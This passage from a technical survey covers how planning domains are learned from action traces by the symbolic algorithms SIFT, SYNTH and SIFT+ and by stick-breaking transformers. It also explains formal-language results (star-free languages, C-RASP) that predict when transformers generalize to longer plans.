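SIFT represents a candidate predicate as a set of action patterns, each giving an action that changes the predicate and the arguments involved. For example, stack[1] means that stack changes an atom about its first argument, and stack[] means that it changes an atom with no arguments. Handempty corresponds to the set {pick-up[], put-down[], stack[], unstack[]}. The set does not specify which actions make the atom true and which make it false.

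SIFT infers object types from the traces to keep the list of candidates short. If the same object appears in two argument positions, those positions must have the same type. In Gripper, types and a fixed ordering of arguments reduce the two-argument candidates from 16,383 to 12.

**Comparing consecutive actions.** For each candidate atom, SIFT picks out the actions in a trace that would change it. If two of these occur with no other such action between them, one must make the atom true and the other false. The plan for Sussman's anomaly is unstack, put-down, pick-up, stack, pick-up, stack. Every action in this plan changes the handempty candidate, so neighbouring actions must have opposite effects. This works if put-down and stack make the atom true while unstack and pick-up make it false. The reverse assignment also works, in which case the atom means that the hand is full. SIFT can use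 either because its models allow negated preconditions.

SIFT discards a candidate that only pick-up[] changes. The plan has two pick-ups with no other relevant action in between, so pick-up would have to reverse its own effect. Another false candidate, {pick-up[], stack[]}, is consistent with this plan because the two actions alternate. A trace in which the hand picks up a block, puts it down and picks it up again would eliminate this second candidate.

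**Testing consistency.** For each pattern, SIFT uses a Boolean variable that is true if the pattern makes the atom true. The constraint that patterns p and q have opposite effects becomes

(p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)

A formula made of such two-part clauses is in 2-CNF, and a computer can quickly determine whether any assignment satisfies it. SIFT gives one pattern a value and follows the constraints to the others until it has assigned them all or reached a contradiction. This takes time linear in the number of patterns. When the learner also knows that two traces start from or arrive at the same state, this adds constraints that two patterns have the same effect, which can also be written in 2-CNF.

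SIFT builds the domain from the surviving candidates, which become the predicates, and their assigned values become add and delete effects. It can then work out when each atom was true in the traces. It finds preconditions by intersection, as in the visible-state case, but with the predicates it has constructed.

### What SIFT assumes and recovers

SIFT assumes a well-formed domain, in which every listed effect changes the state whenever the action is applied. Without this assumption, two consecutive actions could both make an atom true, and SIFT's comparison of neighbouring actions would fail. The version of Gripper that permits move(A, A) breaks the assumption. A single move(A, A) in the traces would require both argument positions of move to have the same effect on the robot's location, but ordinary moves require opposite effects, so SIFT would discard the location predicate. Well-formedness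 also affects which domains transformers can generalize in.

In a well-formed domain, SIFT never discards a real predicate, whatever traces it receives. Gösgens and colleagues also prove that some finite set of traces is enough to remove every invalid candidate, provided the learner knows which traces share states. The learned domain is then equivalent to the hidden one. They give no formula for how many traces this takes, and they note that checking whether a given set is enough may be undecidable. SIFT's guarantee is weaker than SAM's, but SIFT learns from much less informative data.

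The recovered predicates have no names, and some are redundant. In the four-action version of Blocksworld, SIFT finds nine predicates where the original has five. One of the extras is true of two blocks when either is directly on top of the other. SIFT also cannot reconstruct facts that no action changes, such as which cells of a grid are adjacent. Instead, it records which combinations of arguments occurred in the traces, and a new instance has to include this information.

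Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 domains, including variants. They usually trained it on five random traces from one instance, then checked on a larger instance whether the learned domain accepted valid action sequences and rejected inapplicable actions. SIFT passed every test in 12 of the 14 domains. In Blocksworld, a domain learned from five 85-action traces with seven blocks also worked with eight. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a domain learned from 200-action traces on a three-by-three board also worked on a four-by-four board. When trained on only one trace in a separate test, SIFT still passed every test in Blocksworld and Gripper, but its success rate fell to 44% in Logistics.

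The two failures were Grid, where a robot uses keys to open locked cells, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes. Even with traces of 10,000 actions, the success rates were 0% and 4%, respectively. Random walks in these domains get stuck in dead ends, after which further actions provide little new information. Gösgens and colleagues then added actions that reverse earlier ones, relocking a cell in Grid and pulling a box in Sokoban. With these additions, SIFT passed every test with traces of 800 actions in Grid and 300 in Sokoban.

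Grid has another problem, which more sampling cannot fix. A robot can open a given lock only once in a trace, from one cell, so the trace cannot show that opening it from another cell would lead to the same state. When given information about shared states, SIFT learned both original domains. It could also process the complete state graph of the three-by-three puzzle, with 181,440 states and 483,840 transitions, in a little over three hours.

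SIFT receives more information than a network with one token per ground action, because it knows which actions share a name or an object.

### When the actions leave out objects

STRIPS requires an action to name every object whose atoms it changes. For example, unstack(C, A) has to name A because A becomes clear, but a person recording a robot's actions might write only "unstack C". In *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) recover such missing arguments with an algorithm called SYNTH, which requires states in its input traces.

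For each action, SYNTH searches for a description that identifies exactly one object every time the action occurs. For "unstack C", one such description is "the block that C is on". SYNTH can also use one object to find the next. In the sliding-tile puzzle, where the recorded actions are only up, down, left and right, it identifies the blank cell, then the neighbouring cell, then the tile there. It treats these objects as ordinary arguments and learns preconditions and effects from the visible states.

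On 14 domains, with about half of the original arguments missing, SYNTH used one random trace to learn a domain that passed every test. It also does not need every predicate. In a version of Blocksworld with no hand, it can learn without ontable, because a block is on the table exactly when it is on no other block. But small training instances can cause errors, because a description may happen to fit only one object. In one version of the sliding-tile puzzle, SYNTH needed a five-by-five board to avoid this problem.

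*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines SIFT and SYNTH so that the learner needs little or none of the state. Suppose Blocksworld traces mention only the lower block for stack and no block for put-down. The combined algorithm, SIFT+, looks for predicates that can be true of only one object at a time. It finds one that pick-up and unstack make true of the block they name, and that put-down and stack make false. This predicate is holding, and it identifies the block missing from each stack and put-down. With that block restored, SIFT+ can learn on(x, y), which then identifies the lower block in each unstack.

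Two variants, SYNTH+ and Local SYNTH+, also use some information about states. For each algorithm, Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner prove that suitable traces are enough to learn a domain equivalent to the hidden one, under these conditions:

| Algorithm | What it sees besides incomplete actions | Conditions on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | The states | Well-formed; preconditions identify the missing objects one at a time |
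| SIFT+ | Nothing about the atoms in the states | Well-formed; every reachable state can lead back to the start; no circular dependencies between missing objects and predicates |
| SYNTH+ | Every atom of some chosen predicates | As for SIFT+, but visible predicates cannot cause circular dependencies |
| Local SYNTH+ | As for SYNTH+, but for some predicates only atoms about objects involved in currently applicable actions | As for SYNTH+; any visible predicate that identifies a missing object by itself must be fully visible |

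The local version suits an agent that sees only its surroundings. It can learn the sliding-tile puzzle from actions with no arguments if it always sees the blank's position and the tiles it could move.

SIFT+ passed every test in 14 domains after learning from traces with, on average, 55% of the original action arguments. SYNTH+ also passed every test in three domains that SIFT+ and SYNTH cannot learn from the same inputs. In its version of Sokoban, the input included the layout of the grid but not the positions of the agent or the boxes.

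These traces still contained more information than a plain list of actions, because they also recorded when different action sequences led to the same state. Learning can also require a lot of computation when arguments are missing. In Driverlog, where drivers use trucks to deliver packages, SIFT+ tested about 1.5 million candidate predicates for identifying a missing object, and learning took 31 hours.

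## How attention can track which atoms are true

SIFT and the other symbolic algorithms keep explicit lists of candidate predicates. A transformer that receives only a sequence of actions has no such lists, but to determine whether the next action can be applied, it must track which atoms the earlier actions have left true. Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that one attention layer is enough, because whether a precondition holds depends on only one earlier action.

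### The last change to each atom

In STRIPS, an atom keeps its value until an action changes it, and an action has the same effects in every state where it is applied. Whether an atom is true now therefore depends only on whether the last action that affected it added or deleted it.

Under the consistency test described earlier, action aᵢ in a trace a₁, …, aₙ is applicable exactly when, for each of its preconditions, the last earlier action to affect that atom added it, or no earlier action affected it. A trace is positive if every action in it is applicable, and negative otherwise.

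Take the trace pick-up A, stack A B, pick-up B. The last action has three preconditions:

| Precondition of pick-up B | Effect of pick-up A | Effect of stack A B | Value before pick-up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| handempty | deletes it | adds it | true |
| clear(B) | none | deletes it | false |
| ontable(B) | none | none | true, because nothing changed it |

The hand is free again, but A is now on top of B, so the third action is inapplicable. A network that attended to the first change to handempty instead of the last would wrongly predict that the hand is full.

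This shortcut works only if each action always has the same effects. If a single "press" action toggled a light, the last press would not determine whether the light is on, because that would depend on whether the number of presses was odd or even. STRIPS rules out such actions, so a STRIPS domain needs one action for switching the light on and another for switching it off.

### One attention head per atom

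The STRIPS Transformer, the first of two networks that Núñez-Molina and colleagues introduce, builds this test into its architecture. It has a single layer with one attention head for each atom. For each atom p and action a, it stores three numbers between 0 and 1, which take these values when the network represents the domain correctly:

- The query Q is 1 if p is a precondition of a, and 0 otherwise.
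- The key K is 1 if a affects p, and 0 otherwise.
- The value V is 1 if a deletes p, and 0 otherwise.

For eight blocks, this comes to 81 × 128 × 3 = 31,104 numbers, which are the table of ground preconditions and effects in another form.

The head for p gives each earlier position j a score:

S(i, j) = Q(i) · K(j)

The score is 1 when aᵢ requires p and aⱼ affects it. Several earlier actions may score 1, and the head has to pick out the last of them. It does so with a formula called stick-breaking attention, which turns the scores into weights:

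w(i, j) = S(i, j) · Πⱼ﹤ₖ﹤ᵢ (1 − S(i, k))

The product runs over the positions between j and i. If any action there also scores 1, one factor is zero and position j gets no weight. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values:

yₚ(i) = Σⱼ﹤ᵢ w(i, j) · V(j)

This is 1 if aᵢ requires p and the last change to p deleted it. For the third action in the example, the three relevant heads compute:

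| Head | Scores (pick-up A, stack A B) | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handempty | 1, 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| clear(B) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| ontable(B) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the handempty head, both earlier actions have the same score, but all the weight goes to stack A B because it came later. In the ontable(B) head, neither action gets any weight, and the output of 0 means that this atom does not prevent the action being checked.

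Two more formulas combine the outputs, first over atoms and then over the whole trace:

y(i) = 1 − Πₚ (1 − yₚ(i))

f = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − y(i))

When every number is 0 or 1, each formula is a logical OR. An action is inapplicable if at least one head outputs 1, and a trace is negative if at least one action is inapplicable. Here y(3) = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1)(1 − 0) = 1, so f = 1.

The formulas also accept values between 0 and 1, which lets gradient descent adjust the numbers a little at a time. Suppose a half-trained network stores 0.9 wherever the correct number is 1, and 0.1 wherever it is 0. For the third action, the handempty head outputs about 0.22, the clear(B) head 0.73 and the ontable(B) head 0.02. The soft OR of these three is about 0.79, which is closer to the correct answer of 1 than to 0.

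Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that if the stored numbers match the true preconditions and effects, f gives the correct answer for every trace, however long. The theorem guarantees that a perfect setting of the numbers exists, but not that training will find it.

### Stick-breaking and softmax attention

Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, developed this kind of attention for large language models, building on earlier work by others. The name comes from a picture of attention as a stick of length one. Starting at the most recent token and moving backwards, the network breaks off part of what remains of the stick for each token. In a general-purpose transformer, the score that sets the size of each piece comes from the usual query and key vectors:

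S(i, j) = σ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two tokens have equal scores, the later one gets at least as much weight, so the network can use the order of tokens without positional encodings. The weights may also sum to less than 1, so a head can attend to nothing.

In ordinary softmax attention, by contrast, the weights must sum to one, and equal scores get equal weights. In the handempty head, pick-up A and stack A B would each get a weight of one half, so the output would be 0.5. If the hand had picked up and released blocks a hundred times, the output would still be close to 0.5, whichever action came last. A softmax network therefore needs some other way to find the latest change, such as positional encodings.

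Tan and colleagues tested this difference with a task in which variables repeatedly receive new values and the network must recall the current one. They compared two-layer networks on sequences of 768 tokens. The network with softmax attention and rotary encodings, which represent the distance between tokens by rotating the query and key vectors, handled up to 128 pairs of variables and values. The network with stick-breaking attention handled 192, the most they tried. In a smaller example, the softmax network attended to an old assignment instead of the latest one. Their implementation of stick-breaking attention was slower, processing 29% fewer tokens per day than a highly optimized version of softmax attention.

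### Which sets of traces attention can recognize

The design of the STRIPS Transformer comes from a result about formal languages, which are sets of sequences. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, the head chooses either the first or the last of them.

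B-RASP is a small programming language for describing hard-attention transformers. Its only data are lists of true-or-false values, one for each position in the sequence. A B-RASP program can combine values at the same position with AND, OR and NOT. It can also look up the first or last position that meets some condition and copy a value from there, with a default if no position qualifies. Every B-RASP program can be turned into a hard-attention transformer, and vice versa. Finding the last change to an atom p takes a single lookup, which finds the last earlier action that affects p and returns whether that action deletes p, or "no" if there is no such action.

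Yang and colleagues prove that transformers which look only at earlier positions and break ties towards the last one recognize exactly the star-free languages. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement (all sequences not in a set), without an operation for unlimited repetition. The set of sequences ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because it contains exactly the sequences of a's and b's that start with a, end with b and never have the same symbol twice in a row. The set of even-length sequences of a's is not star-free, because recognizing it requires counting modulo two, as with the light switch.

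Lin and Bercher (2022), in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, compare the solutions of planning problems with star-free and other languages, and Núñez-Molina and colleagues cite them for the fact that the valid traces of a STRIPS domain form a star-free language. The last-change test leads to a short proof. A trace is negative exactly when, for some atom p, it has this form:

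(anything) (an action that deletes p) (actions that do not affect p) (an action that requires p) (anything)

The middle part is star-free, even though it looks like unlimited repetition, because it is the complement of "sequences that contain an action affecting p". There are finitely many atoms, so the union over all of them is also star-free, and so is its complement, the set of positive traces.

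Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show in *Unique Hard Attention* that hard attention is strictly weaker if it breaks ties by always choosing the first of the equally good positions. Combining this with an earlier result, they find that softmax transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encodings have exactly this weaker power. Such a network can recognize a language only if some automaton for it never returns to a state it has left. Traces of a hand repeatedly picking up and putting down one block fail this condition, because the block keeps moving between "held" and "on the table". So no network of this kind can judge these traces correctly at every length. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why transformers struggle with the flip-flop language, another test of recalling the latest value.

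These theorems do not determine how practical transformers behave. Most have positional encodings, which can help a softmax network find the latest change, at least at the lengths it was trained on. Experiments are needed to test whether that ability carries over to longer traces.

### The Stick-Breaking Transformer and its training data

The second network that Núñez-Molina and colleagues introduce, the Stick-Breaking Transformer, is much closer to a standard transformer. It has learned embeddings, several layers with several heads each, and the usual feed-forward networks, but it uses stick-breaking attention instead of softmax and has no positional encodings. Its heads are not assigned to particular atoms, and none of its parameters represents a precondition or an effect. At each position, it outputs the probability that the action there is inapplicable.

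They trained both networks on five domains, each in two sizes. The larger versions were Blocksworld with eight blocks, Ferry with eight cars and seven ports, a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles, a seven-by-seven maze, and Logistics with five cities and four packages. Each version has a fixed set of objects, so its set of ground actions is also fixed.

For most domains, the training set had 100,000 traces, each with up to 50 domain actions plus the set-up and test tokens described earlier. At each step, the trace generator chose an applicable or an inapplicable action with equal probability and labelled it accordingly. Inapplicable actions leave the state unchanged, so later positions could not attend to them during training. The training objective gave inapplicable actions 999 times the weight of applicable ones.

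Núñez-Molina and colleagues call this next-token prediction, since classifying every possible next action as valid or invalid identifies which tokens may follow. But an ordinary language model learns only from tokens that did come next. Here, about half of the domain actions are examples labelled as invalid, whereas SIFT learns without any such examples.

The 200,000 test traces each had up to 200 domain actions. Half contained only applicable actions, and the other half ended with a single inapplicable one. In the large maze, training traces had up to 200 actions and test traces up to 400, because the network did not learn successfully from shorter training traces. A trace counted as correct only if the network judged every token in it correctly, including the set-up and test tokens.

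### Extracting the rules

Rules are easy to extract from the STRIPS Transformer. Each stored number becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which gives a table of preconditions and effects.

The Stick-Breaking Transformer has no such table, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues reconstruct states from the network's predictions. They take the beginning of a training trace, append the token test-p, and check whether the network classifies test-p as applicable. If so, they count p as true at that point. Doing this for every atom gives a complete state, and repeating it after every action gives a sequence of states. For eight blocks, 100,000 traces averaging 25 actions require about 210 million such checks.

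The remaining steps resemble learning from visible states. The method treats an atom as a precondition of an action if the atom is true in at least 95% of the reconstructed states just before that action. It treats the atom as an add or delete effect if that is the most common change to the atom when the action occurs. The threshold and majority vote let the method recover the correct rules even when the network makes some mistakes.

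The atoms in these rules come from the test tokens, not from the network. The rules are ground, with one for each of the 128 Blocksworld actions, and a later step that doesn't use the network turns them into four schemas.

An ordinary planner called Mimir then uses the extracted rules to solve new problems, so a high planning score shows that the rules are good enough for a planner, not that the network can plan.

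### Results on longer traces

For comparison, Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained two softmax transformers, one with sinusoidal encodings, which mark each position with a fixed pattern of waves, and one with rotary encodings. All three networks classified at least 99.4% of the training traces correctly in every large domain. On the longer test traces, their accuracy was very different:

| Large domain | Stick-breaking | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
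|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
| Logistics | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |

With sinusoidal encodings, the network probably handles familiar trace lengths well but makes at least one mistake in nearly every longer trace. Trace lengths in the test set are spread evenly from 0 to 200 actions, so about a quarter of the traces are no longer than those in training. In the maze, where training traces had up to 200 actions and test traces up to 400, the share is about half. The network's scores are close to these shares. Rotary encodings extend the range somewhat, but not nearly to 200 actions.

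However, when Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted rules by probing each network on short training traces, a planner using any of the three sets of rules solved 100% of the planning problems in four domains and 98% in the maze. These problems had initial states and goals that were not in the training data, and in Blocksworld the plans had 27 actions on average. The softmax networks tracked the state well enough within the lengths they were trained on to reveal the correct rules. The rules work for plans of any length because the planner applies them one step at a time.

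Probing on the long test traces gave much worse rules for the softmax networks. With sinusoidal encodings, the extracted rules solved at most 1% of problems in any domain. With rotary encodings, they solved 32% in Logistics, 25% in Ferry and at most 2% elsewhere. The rules from the Stick-Breaking Transformer still solved every problem in four domains and 93% in the maze.

A network can also classify traces almost perfectly and still yield poor rules. In one version of the large maze, all training traces started from one of 50 fixed states. The Stick-Breaking Transformer then classified essentially all of the long test traces correctly, but the extracted rules solved only 64% of the planning problems. With 100 starting states, the share solved rose to 99%. In every failure, the planner found no plan, which suggests that the rules wrongly forbade some actions. Extraction keeps as a precondition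 any atom that was nearly always true before an action, so too little variety in the starting states could easily produce false preconditions.

Learning rules that solve planning problems also took less data than learning to classify long traces accurately. In Blocksworld with eight blocks, Núñez-Molina and colleagues found that 1,000 training traces were enough to learn rules that solved every planning problem. The Stick-Breaking Transformer needed 5,000 traces to classify more than 90% of long traces correctly, and 100,000 to reach 99.9%. SAM needed far less data in Blocksworld, but it is given every state and learns lifted rules.

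### Why the more symbolic network is harder to train

One might expect the STRIPS Transformer to do better, since its architecture already contains the idea of preconditions and effects and a perfect solution is guaranteed to exist. It did worse in all five domains. These are its averages over three training runs in the large versions, with initial states given atom by atom:

| Large domain | Training traces correct | Long test traces correct | Planning problems solved | Solved with Stick-Breaking Transformer |
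|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 54.4% | 28.6% | 53% | 100% |
| Ferry | 74.2% | 53.8% | 28% | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 98.6% | 65.0% | 63% | 100% |
| Maze | 15.8% | 2.1% | 0% | 98% |
| Logistics | 95.9% | 90.2% | 88% | 100% |

In Blocksworld, Ferry and the maze, the network often failed even on its training traces, so the main problem there was fitting the data rather than generalizing from it. Results also varied a lot between runs. The best Blocksworld run classified 97.9% of training traces correctly, and its rules solved 94% of the planning problems.

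Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that this architecture is harder to optimize by gradient descent. In Blocksworld, the STRIPS Transformer did poorly with fewer than 50,000 traces, and its accuracy on the training data was lower too, although a small training set is normally easier to fit. They suggest that more varied data make gradient descent less likely to get stuck in a poor solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

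Two features of the formulas could cause this. The score is a query times a key, so when the query is zero, the head outputs zero whatever the key and value are, and training gets no signal about how to change them. Small errors also add up in the soft OR. If each of 81 heads outputs 0.02 for an applicable action, the combined output is 1 − 0.98⁸¹, or about 0.81, and the action looks inapplicable. For the runs in the table, Núñez-Molina and colleagues started all queries and keys below 0.1, so that actions began with almost no preconditions or effects. A standard transformer has many more ways to represent the same function, which may make a good one easier to find.

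A shorter description of the initial state sometimes helped. When each of 100 fixed initial states was represented by a single token, the STRIPS Transformer classified every Blocksworld training trace correctly, and its rules solved 91% of problems. But in Logistics, the same change reduced planning success from 88% to 38%.

Incorrect extracted rules can be too permissive or too strict. In the sliding-tile puzzle with 100 fixed starting states, the planner produced plans with an inapplicable action for 31% of problems. In Blocksworld with atom-by-atom initial states, it found no plan for 45% of problems.

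The STRIPS Transformer may also learn atoms of its own. In one Blocksworld run, the preconditions of its rule for stack_A_B were clear(B) and two such atoms, p80 and p99. The action deletes p99, so p99 may play a role similar to holding(A). Neither p80 nor p99 appears in initial states or goals, so there is no set-up or test token with which to translate them. Unlike the true action, the learned rule does not add clear(A). This omission would be harmless if the learned rules for picking up A did not delete clear(A), because no action that needs clear(A) is possible while the hand holds A.

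### How much the named atoms help

Test tokens make the prediction task longer and harder, since the network must judge every atom at the end of a trace as well as every action. Yet Núñez-Molina and colleagues found that they improved the Stick-Breaking Transformer's accuracy on long traces in Blocksworld with eight blocks:

| Initial states in training | Without test tokens | With test tokens |
|---|---|---|
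| One fixed state | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| 100 fixed states, one token each | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| Any state, given atom by atom | 95.1% | 99.8% |

They attribute the benefit to the tests pushing the network to track each atom separately, which carries over better to long traces than other ways of fitting the training data. The benefit was largest with 100 fixed states, where the network otherwise gets no information about what the starting states have in common. The STRIPS Transformer, which already has a head for each atom, did not benefit consistently.

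When the initial state is fixed and there are no test tokens, the training data contain no atom names. The Stick-Breaking Transformer still classified 96.1% of the long traces correctly, so it must have learned to track most of the relevant state information from labelled actions alone.

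## Why some domains allow generalization to longer plans and others do not

Ordinary softmax attention is bad at finding the latest change to an atom, but in many domains a network can instead count how many earlier actions made the atom true and how many made it false. Sarrof and colleagues show that whether this count gives the right answer depends on how a domain's effects work. They use this to predict in which domains a transformer trained on short plans will also classify long ones correctly.

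Their task is plan verification, so the network gives one verdict on a whole plan.

### Four classes of domain

| Class | What effects can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Actions only make atoms true | A robot that moves from room A to room B then counts as being in both |
| Well-formed | Every listed effect changes the state whenever the action is applied | A red ball can go into a bag only if the bag has no red ball yet |
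| General STRIPS | Effects are fixed, but may change nothing | Adding a red ball is always allowed, and does nothing if the bag already has one |
| Conditional effects | An action's effects depend on the current state | Pressing a light turns it on if it was off, and off if it was on |

Delete-free domains look artificial, but planners commonly use delete-free versions of a problem to estimate how far away the goal is.

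Blocksworld is well-formed, although its schemas do not make this obvious. Put-down(x) adds handempty but has no explicit precondition that handempty is false. It does require the hand to be holding x, and whenever that is true in a state reachable from a sensible initial state, handempty is false. SIFT's stricter version of well-formedness depends only on the text of the schemas, and few benchmark domains satisfy it.

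Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition's Learning Track by hand, using the schemas and the programs that generate instances. They judged seven well-formed. In Ferry, one of the seven, boarding a car makes on(car) true. The preconditions don't rule out that the car is already on board, but every generated instance starts with each car at exactly one port, and the actions keep each car in one place, either at a port or on board. Satellite is not well-formed, because a satellite can photograph the same target twice, and the second photograph changes nothing. This repetition doesn't necessarily make verification hard, because no action deletes the fact that a photograph exists, so a network only has to check whether at least one action has added it.

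### Truth by counting

In a well-formed domain, two actions in a valid plan cannot both make an atom true unless another action makes it false in between. The atom's current value is therefore

value = initial value + number of adds − number of deletes

where the initial value is 1 if the atom is in the initial state and 0 otherwise. In the plan for Sussman's anomaly, stack(B, C) requires clear(C). C starts clear, unstack(C, A) deletes clear(C), and put-down(C) adds it back, so the value is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the action is applicable. Stack(B, C) then deletes clear(C), which brings the value to 0.

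Softmax attention suits this sum because the sum does not depend on the order of the actions. A head that gives equal weight to all n tokens so far cannot find the last change to clear(C), but it can compute the sum divided by n. Suppose its value is +1 for a token that makes clear(C) true, including one in the initial state, −1 for a token that makes it false, and 0 for any other token. The head then outputs 1/n if C is clear and 0 if it is not.

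To verify a whole plan, the network makes this check for every precondition of every action and counts the failures. It accepts the plan if there are none and every goal atom is true at the end. The sums may be wrong after an inapplicable action, but the network has already counted a failure and will reject the plan.

Counting requires more precision as plans get longer, because the network has to distinguish 1/n from 0, where n is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.001. Sarrof and colleagues assume that a network's internal values have unlimited precision, so the difference never rounds to 0. Jerad and colleagues assume fixed precision, which is why they could show that softmax networks without positional encodings eventually fail on the same kind of trace.

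The test is even simpler in delete-free domains, where an atom is true if its initial value plus the number of times it has been added is at least 1. If the robot starts in room A and the plan is move(A, B), move(A, C), move(C, B), the sum for "the robot is in B" reaches 2. A sum above 1 causes no error because no action can delete the atom.

### Repeated adds and toggles

The count breaks in general STRIPS domains. Take an empty bag and two plans:

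- add red, add red, remove red
- add red, remove red, add red

Both plans have two adds and one delete, so adds minus deletes is 1 for each. But in the first plan the second add has no effect, and the bag ends up with no red ball. After the second plan, the bag has one. The plans differ only in the order of their actions, so no rule based on these totals can distinguish them.

Sarrof and colleagues reduce this problem to a domain with one atom and three actions that are always applicable. Action a makes the atom false, b makes it true, and e does nothing. The atom starts false and the goal is to make it true. A plan is valid exactly when its last action other than e is b, so a b e e is valid and b a e e is not. The valid plans form the flip-flop language. Without e, the network would only need to look at the final action, but any number of e actions can follow the last a or b. In a realistic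 domain, actions on other objects have the same role as e.

Conditional effects can make verification depend on whether a number is odd or even, a task known as parity. Suppose three lights in a row are off at the start and must all be off at the end, and pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Pressing light 1 and then light 2 toggles lights 1 and 2 twice and light 3 once, so only light 3 changes. Call this pair of presses a, and call pressing light 1 twice, which changes nothing, b. The plan a b b a is valid because it toggles light 3 twice, but a b is invalid because it leaves light 3 on. A plan made of these pairs is valid exactly when it contains an even number of a's. Plans of the same length can contain any mixture of the two pairs, so the network cannot rely on a plan's length.

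### What C-RASP predicts

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe what softmax transformers can compute. Unlike B-RASP, it cannot look up the last position that meets a condition, but only count how many earlier positions meet it. It can then add, subtract and compare these counts. A program for clear(C) needs three lines:

adds(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where the action adds clear(C)

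deletes(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where the action deletes clear(C)

true(i) = [initial value + adds(i) − deletes(i) ≥ 1]

An extended version, C-RASP[Pos], can also look back a fixed number of positions, for example to find the action name two tokens before an object. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that if a task has a C-RASP[Pos] program, transformers with absolute positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the sequence, will generalize to longer inputs under an idealized model of training. If the program does not use positions, a transformer without positional encodings will also generalize.

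The same authors prove that neither the flip-flop language nor parity has a C-RASP[Pos] program. Flip-flop is star-free, so a hard-attention transformer can recognize it, and this is why Núñez-Molina and colleagues could prove that their architecture can represent every STRIPS domain. C-RASP instead concerns what an ordinary softmax transformer is likely to learn from short examples. Neither the class of star-free languages nor the class of languages with C-RASP programs contains the other. The set of even-length sequences of a's, for example, is not star-free, but it has a program in a version of C-RASP that can test whether a position is odd or even.

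Sarrof and colleagues prove that plan verification has a C-RASP[Pos] program for every delete-free or well-formed domain with a fixed set of objects. They also show that some general STRIPS domains and some domains with conditional effects have no such program, though others of both kinds may have one. The lack of a program does not by itself prove that training must fail.

However, experiments on other tasks fit the prediction well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on a range of algorithmic and formal-language problems and found that they generalized to longer inputs only on those with a program. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on sequences of up to 200 symbols remained accurate on sequences of up to 500 for languages in C-RASP, but their accuracy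 fell steadily with length for languages outside it.

### More objects than in training

A C-RASP program for plan verification has separate lines for each ground action and atom, so it cannot handle a new object. Sarrof and colleagues therefore introduce C\*-RASP, which splits the vocabulary in two. One part is fixed and contains the names of actions and predicates and the markers between sections. The other contains the object names, which are numbers, and can grow without limit. A program can test whether a token is the word "pick", but it can only compare object tokens with one another, so it cannot test whether a token is object 7.

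It makes these comparisons with a match predicate. Suppose the initial state contains at(b, r), meaning that ball b is in room r, and the plan contains pick(b, r, g), where g is a gripper. Written as tokens, these are "at b r" and "pick b r g". Let j be the position just after the atom, i the position just after the action, and c(k) the object at position k. The two refer to the same ball and room if

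c(i − 3) = c(j − 2) and c(i − 2) = c(j − 1)

The first equation compares the balls and the second compares the rooms. The gripper does not matter. To decide whether at(b, r) is true just before a pick, the program counts matching atoms in the initial state, adds the number of earlier drops of b in r, and subtracts the number of earlier picks of b from r. It needs one pattern for each way an action schema can affect a predicate, so the number of patterns depends on the domain and does not change with the number of balls. With this addition, every delete-free or well-formed domain has a single program that works for any number of objects, but flip-flop and parity still have no such program.

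A real network also needs a trained embedding for each object number and position used at test time. If training sequences have at most 100 tokens and test sequences have 200, the designer can number the positions from a random starting point in each training example, so that the same sequence might occupy positions 1 to 100 or 73 to 172. This trains all 200 position embeddings, and relying on absolute positions doesn't help the network. The designer can shift object numbers in the same way, so that objects 1 to 10 become objects 41 to 50 in another example. A match predicate gives the same result after any such shift because it depends only on whether numbers are equal or differ by a fixed amount.

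### The conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee for C\*-RASP applies to an idealized learner, not to gradient descent. To obtain a network for inputs of length n, this learner proceeds as follows:

- It considers only networks with fixed-precision parameters whose behaviour stays the same when all positions or object numbers shift together.
- It keeps those that give the right answer on every possible input up to length n/2, using at most n/2 consecutive object numbers.
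- From these it chooses the simplest, as measured by a score that penalizes depth, large weights and interactions between distant positions or object numbers.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that if a task has a C\*-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n, the network this learner chooses using inputs of length up to n/2 is correct on inputs of length up to n. The proof relies on the learner choosing from a finite set of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so training inputs that are long enough rule out all the wrong ones.

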